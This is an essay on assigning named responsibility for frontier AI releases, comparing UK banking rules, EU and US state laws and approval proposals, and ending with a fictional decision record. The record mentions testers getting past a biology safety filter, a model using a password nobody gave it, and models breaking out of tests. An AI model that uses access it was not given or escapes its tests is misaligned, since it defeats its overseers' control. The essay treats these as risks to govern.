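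In a survey reported in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 percent of the senior managers and 96 percent of the firms that responded said the rules had changed behavior for the better. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the regulator advised some caution about the result. Reid also pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10 percent of the roughly 1,500 institutions under the regime.

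An independent survey of bank employees is somewhat better evidence. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But that survey had no comparison group either, and more banks took part over time. Firms cut executives' bonuses over nearly 400 incidents between 2014 and 2018, though the regulator could not tell whether the new rules had added to the cuts. In a 2025 consultation, the UK government credited the regime with improving standards but wanted to reduce its burden on firms.

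Weak evidence suggests that naming a person makes that person more careful, and the effect seems smallest for people whom others already hold responsible. Everyone would know to blame Altman or Amodei for a disastrous release, so for them the useful part of an authorization is probably having to write down the risk and the objections before deciding. A name would add more for an executive whom Altman designates, or an official who clears a model in private.

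### Responsibility inside the developer under current rules

The European Union has the most detailed rules on who is responsible. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs:

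- Board members, or a committee of them, oversee how the company handles the risks.
- Executives such as the head of research own the risks that their departments create.
- At least one other executive supports and monitors this work, and may not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the whole arrangement works.

The company must also define an acceptable level of risk in advance, and go ahead only if a model stays within it. The code does not require a particular person to sign for each release, so a committee could make the decision without anyone signing for it. Still, keeping one executive out of research and product development is a good idea, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework reserves the release decision for such a person.

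California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and how it reviews safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. The law covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. A developer has to explain how it makes release decisions, but no individual has to accept a stated risk.

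A company that breaks the law pays only a small fine. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If California proved this, it could fine OpenAI, but the law would not identify the person who let the release go ahead without the assessment.

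New York came closer to naming someone. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such bar. In any case, an executive responsible for compliance only has to make sure the company follows its procedures, and can do that well without ever forming an opinion on whether a model should be released.

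Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a similar view in its advice on carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting developers design their own safety practices while the government checks what they say about them. It also recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.) The paper lists the level of detail in the frameworks among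 the state's important early choices. In making that choice, California could ask companies to name the person who approves each release, at almost no cost to them.

California may soon go much further. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would let it set baseline standards for all developers, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). The proposed powers would help with testing and emergency shutdowns, but the governor's summary doesn't mention anyone who would have to approve an ordinary release.

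### Proposals for approval from outside

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes a mandatory review before every frontier release to determine whether the model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to allow or block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, which is very close to an authorization with an end date.

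Sexton considers two possible reviewers. One is CAISI, which can see classified information but has a budget of only $15 million. He would raise that to at least $100 million a year. The White House could also put pressure on CAISI's decisions. The other is licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations. They would be further from politics, but the AI companies would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. Microsoft's assessors at FedRAMP are a reason to take that warning seriously.

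Sexton also points out that the leading federal bills to create such auditors never require anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block the model. The FRONTIER Act would have an auditor report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. If the auditor reported nothing, the release would go ahead. Sexton is less clear about who should have the power to refuse a release. He says he does not want to give the government a standing veto, but a mandatory review that a model can fail amounts to a veto that someone has to exercise.

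RAND, a research organization, borrowed from FedRAMP explicitly. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and sketched three for AI:

- A new Commerce Department institute would enforce security standards on all high-risk developers, with inspections and the power to suspend operations.
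- An AI branch of FedRAMP would authorize developers that want to sell to the government, after an outside assessment.
- An industry consortium would certify companies that volunteer.

RAND expects the Commerce institute to achieve the most security and to burden companies the most. The FedRAMP version looks easier to set up, since OMB could create it through purchasing rules. But a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government, and strict requirements might lead developers to do that. RAND's proposals mainly aim to protect models from theft and tampering, so an authorized company could still release a model that helps people make weapons.

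A proposed California ballot initiative went furthest toward an approval that expires. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would certify AI companies annually, and could modify or revoke certifications and delay some increases in a model's capabilities. Certifying each company annually would be less work than approving every model, but a company can release several very different models in a year.

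### Legal limits on government approval

A federal official would probably need a new law to have the power to refuse a release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that, under the major questions doctrine, courts would not let an agency find so large a power in an old statute. Mark and Scher see many obstacles even though they favor approval before release and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development.

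Free speech is one of them. In the 1990s a mathematician challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that the rule restricted speech in advance. Courts have since tended to protect software less when it mainly performs a function. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if it did protect a release, they expect courts to accept an approval scheme as an "administrative prior restraint", an advance restriction that courts can uphold if the procedure has enough safeguards. Those safeguards would include clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court, and Lutnick's June letters would have done badly on all three.

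Congress would also have to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because a company that already holds an approval has a stronger claim to a hearing before losing it. The biggest practical worry is that agencies take longer to make rules than developers take to make new models. Congress could write the procedure into the statute and let an agency update only the tests, although agencies can be slow at that too.

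Most of these limits concern an official who can block a release. A law that only required a developer to name its own signer and publish the decision would not block any release, so it should be much easier to defend, though a company might still object to having to publish.

### Where the comparison breaks

There is no agreed catalog of safeguards for frontier models, so an assessor cannot count how many a model fails, as an assessor of a federal system can with a list of controls. RAND's proposal depends on NIST standards "if developed", and those would cover computer security, which is the easier part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that governments also disagree on basic definitions and on which models to cover.

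A short list of mandatory requirements would still be useful. It could include outside testing of the exact version that ships, monitoring for misuse, protection of the weights, and a tested way to switch the model off. But a model could satisfy every item and then do something nobody had thought to test, so the signer should have to state what the testers did not cover. Federal practice transfers worst here because a federal official mostly accepts weaknesses that somebody has found, while the signer for a frontier model also accepts many that nobody has found yet.

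Most of the people put at risk by a frontier model's release have no say in the decision, as with the copied Social Security database. But the officials in that case at least worked for a government that those people could vote out, whereas nobody has given an AI executive the authority to accept the risk of an epidemic on the public's behalf. The executive's signature is better understood as a statement of what the company believes and will answer for.

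Only a government can plausibly accept such a risk for the public. One workable arrangement would cover models above a published capability threshold. A named official would receive the company's decision record two or three weeks before release and could block the release for up to 30 days, with written reasons. Blocking it for longer would require a court's agreement, under a lower standard than the "imminent" catastrophe in Anthropic's leaked bill. The government could then act fast in an emergency, and the developer would know whom to argue with and for how long. A president hostile to a company could also use this power to delay its release for 30 days, which is a real drawback, though a smaller one than the unlimited power that Lutnick claimed in June.

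Revoking an approval works only while the developer controls the model. The developer can withdraw a hosted model when its approval expires, but no one can recall published weights. A signer for open weights should therefore ask for more evidence than for a hosted release, including results from tests like those OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, on a version deliberately retrained to be dangerous. Hosting the model for some months first would supply part of that evidence. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so the signer for a hosted model also accepts the risk of theft.

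The last difference is that a senior executive at an AI company may gain or lose a fortune depending on how its models sell. British and EU rules suggest partial remedies. The signer could be an executive who runs neither research nor product development, as the EU code requires of at least one executive. The company could defer part of the signer's pay for several years and cancel it if the signer turned out to have ignored evidence, as British banks can do. The board's safety committee, rather than the chief executive, could have the power to dismiss the signer.

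None of this would make the signer independent, because a large loss of revenue would still hurt colleagues and probably reduce the value of the signer's own shares. Giving the signer the decision also means taking it away from the chief executive, who has the most power to stop a release. A reasonable compromise is to require approval from both, and to let only the board overrule the signer, in writing.

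### Scapegoats and refusals

When American regulators proposed naming audit partners, accounting firms objected that a single name would give the false impression that one person was responsible for a team's work. People could make the same objection to naming one person for a model that hundreds of employees built and tested. A cynical company might also choose a fairly junior signer to take the blame.

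The British "reasonable steps" rule handles part of this well. A signer who asked the right questions and got false answers would have a defense, and the written record would show who had supplied the answers. A company should also have to give the job to someone who can stop a release. Most people the British regulator consulted thought individual and board responsibility complemented each other, and the early nervousness about the regime faded.

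Someone who signs a release is more likely to face no consequences than to be made a scapegoat. In about four and a half years, British firms notified the regulator of disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times, out of roughly 7,850 senior roles. The regulator itself thought its notification figures looked modest. Neither of the Social Security officials who approved the copied database has publicly faced any penalty.

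Choosing the signer is also a problem. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which audit firms respond to the naming of partners by assigning them to clients in ways that hold back their careers and lower audit quality. An AI company could more simply appoint someone inclined to approve its releases. A published record of each signer's decisions, including refusals, would make this easier to notice after a few years.

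The opposite objection is that a named signer will refuse everything. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model that gives this some support, in which partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than would be ideal once others can identify them. But a company is mostly under pressure to release, since each month of delay loses revenue and may let a competitor go first, so a somewhat more cautious signer would probably be an improvement.

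A government reviewer is more likely to be too cautious, for the same reason as an authorizing official at the Pentagon, who may be blamed for a breach but not for a delay. A fixed deadline and a requirement to give written reasons would help. So would letting the release go ahead by default if the reviewer misses the deadline, although an overworked office would then let some models through without review.

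Refusals can also be informal. By late 2020 the British regulator had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior job, but in one year firms withdrew 98 of 1,360 applications, some presumably to avoid a rejection. A developer that delays a model after a private conversation with officials, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, is in much the same position. The reviewer should therefore have to record withdrawals and requested delays as well as formal decisions.

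Conditional approval is usually the best choice for a model that is promising but poorly understood. British regulators could approve senior managers for a limited time or with conditions, but they used this power much less often than anyone had expected. Apparently, having the option isn't enough to make people use it. It would be better to include an end date in every approval by default and let the signer argue for leaving it out.

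### A one-page decision record

The record below is for Ostrander 4, a fictional model from a fictional company, Ostrander AI. The company's testers have found a weakness that it can probably fix in six weeks, but its sales staff want to launch now.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | I approve a limited release of Ostrander 4 from March 2, 2027. |
| Signer | Joan Pettersen, chief risk officer. I do not run research or product development. Only the board's safety committee can dismiss me. |
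| Scope | The version that finished training on January 22, with the filters of February 12. Up to 3,000 business customers whose identity we have checked may use it on our servers. I am not approving public access, use without filters, or release of the weights. |
| Evidence | Our test report of February 19 and the report of February 26 by Westover, our outside assessor. Both teams tested this exact version. Neither tested it on tasks longer than three days. |
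| Residual risk | In 400 hours of trying, testers got past the biology filter three times. The answers could have saved a trained biologist some work on a known pathogen. I think it very unlikely that anyone will cause mass deaths this way before the end date, but I can't support a number. Most of the people at risk are not our customers and have not agreed to it. In 2 of 500 long coding tasks, the model also used a password that nobody had given it. |
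| Recorded dissent | Peter Laszlo, who leads biology testing, recommends waiting six weeks for the new filter. Two of his testers found all three gaps within a week, and customers will have months. I agree that the present filter is too weak for the public. I am going ahead because we know who each customer is and can close an account within minutes. |
| Conditions | Staff will read every conversation that the biology filter flags within 12 hours. Engineers will install the new filter by April 16, and Westover will retest it by April 30. If either date slips, we take no new customers until the filter passes. |
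| End date | June 30. Without a new signed decision, we take no new customers from July 1 and end all access on July 31. |
| Events that reopen the decision | I will decide again in writing within three days if a customer gets past the biology filter, if this model or a close relative breaks out of a test, if we retrain the model or give it new tools, or if Westover asks. A new signer must also decide again. |
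| Events that revoke it | The duty officer will switch the model off immediately if it breaks into an outside system, or if customers get past the biology filter again after we thought we had repaired it. Only a new signed decision can turn it back on. If someone steals the weights, we will tell the government the same day, since switching off our own copy won't help. |
| Copies | The board's safety committee, all staff and the government reviewer received this record on February 27. We will publish it by March 12 and mark any redactions. |

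A reader can disagree with Pettersen, because Laszlo has a good argument and business customers whose identity the company has checked may still have careless or malicious employees. But the line for dissent records Laszlo's warning, so Pettersen can't later say that nobody warned her, and Laszlo doesn't have to leak a memo to show that he did. The same line could have recorded Fryer's objection to launching HealthCare.gov, or the unease of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o.

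The end date has two stages because at OPM the only penalty for an expired authorization was a shutdown that nobody wanted to order. Refusing new customers costs little enough that a company might do it. The date for ending all access is less credible, because a company with 3,000 paying customers would be tempted to sign a quick extension in the last week of June. The board's committee could discourage that by requiring a new outside assessment before any extension.

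Most of the events that reopen or revoke the decision come from real cases, such as the break-in by Mythos 5.

If Ostrander wanted to publish the weights, Pettersen could fill in the lines for the signer, the evidence, the residual risk and the dissent as before. She would have to leave the end date and the revocation line blank, and most of the conditions would be unenforceable. To sign, she would have to accept the three gaps in the biology filter permanently, for anyone who downloaded the model, knowing that they could remove the filter.
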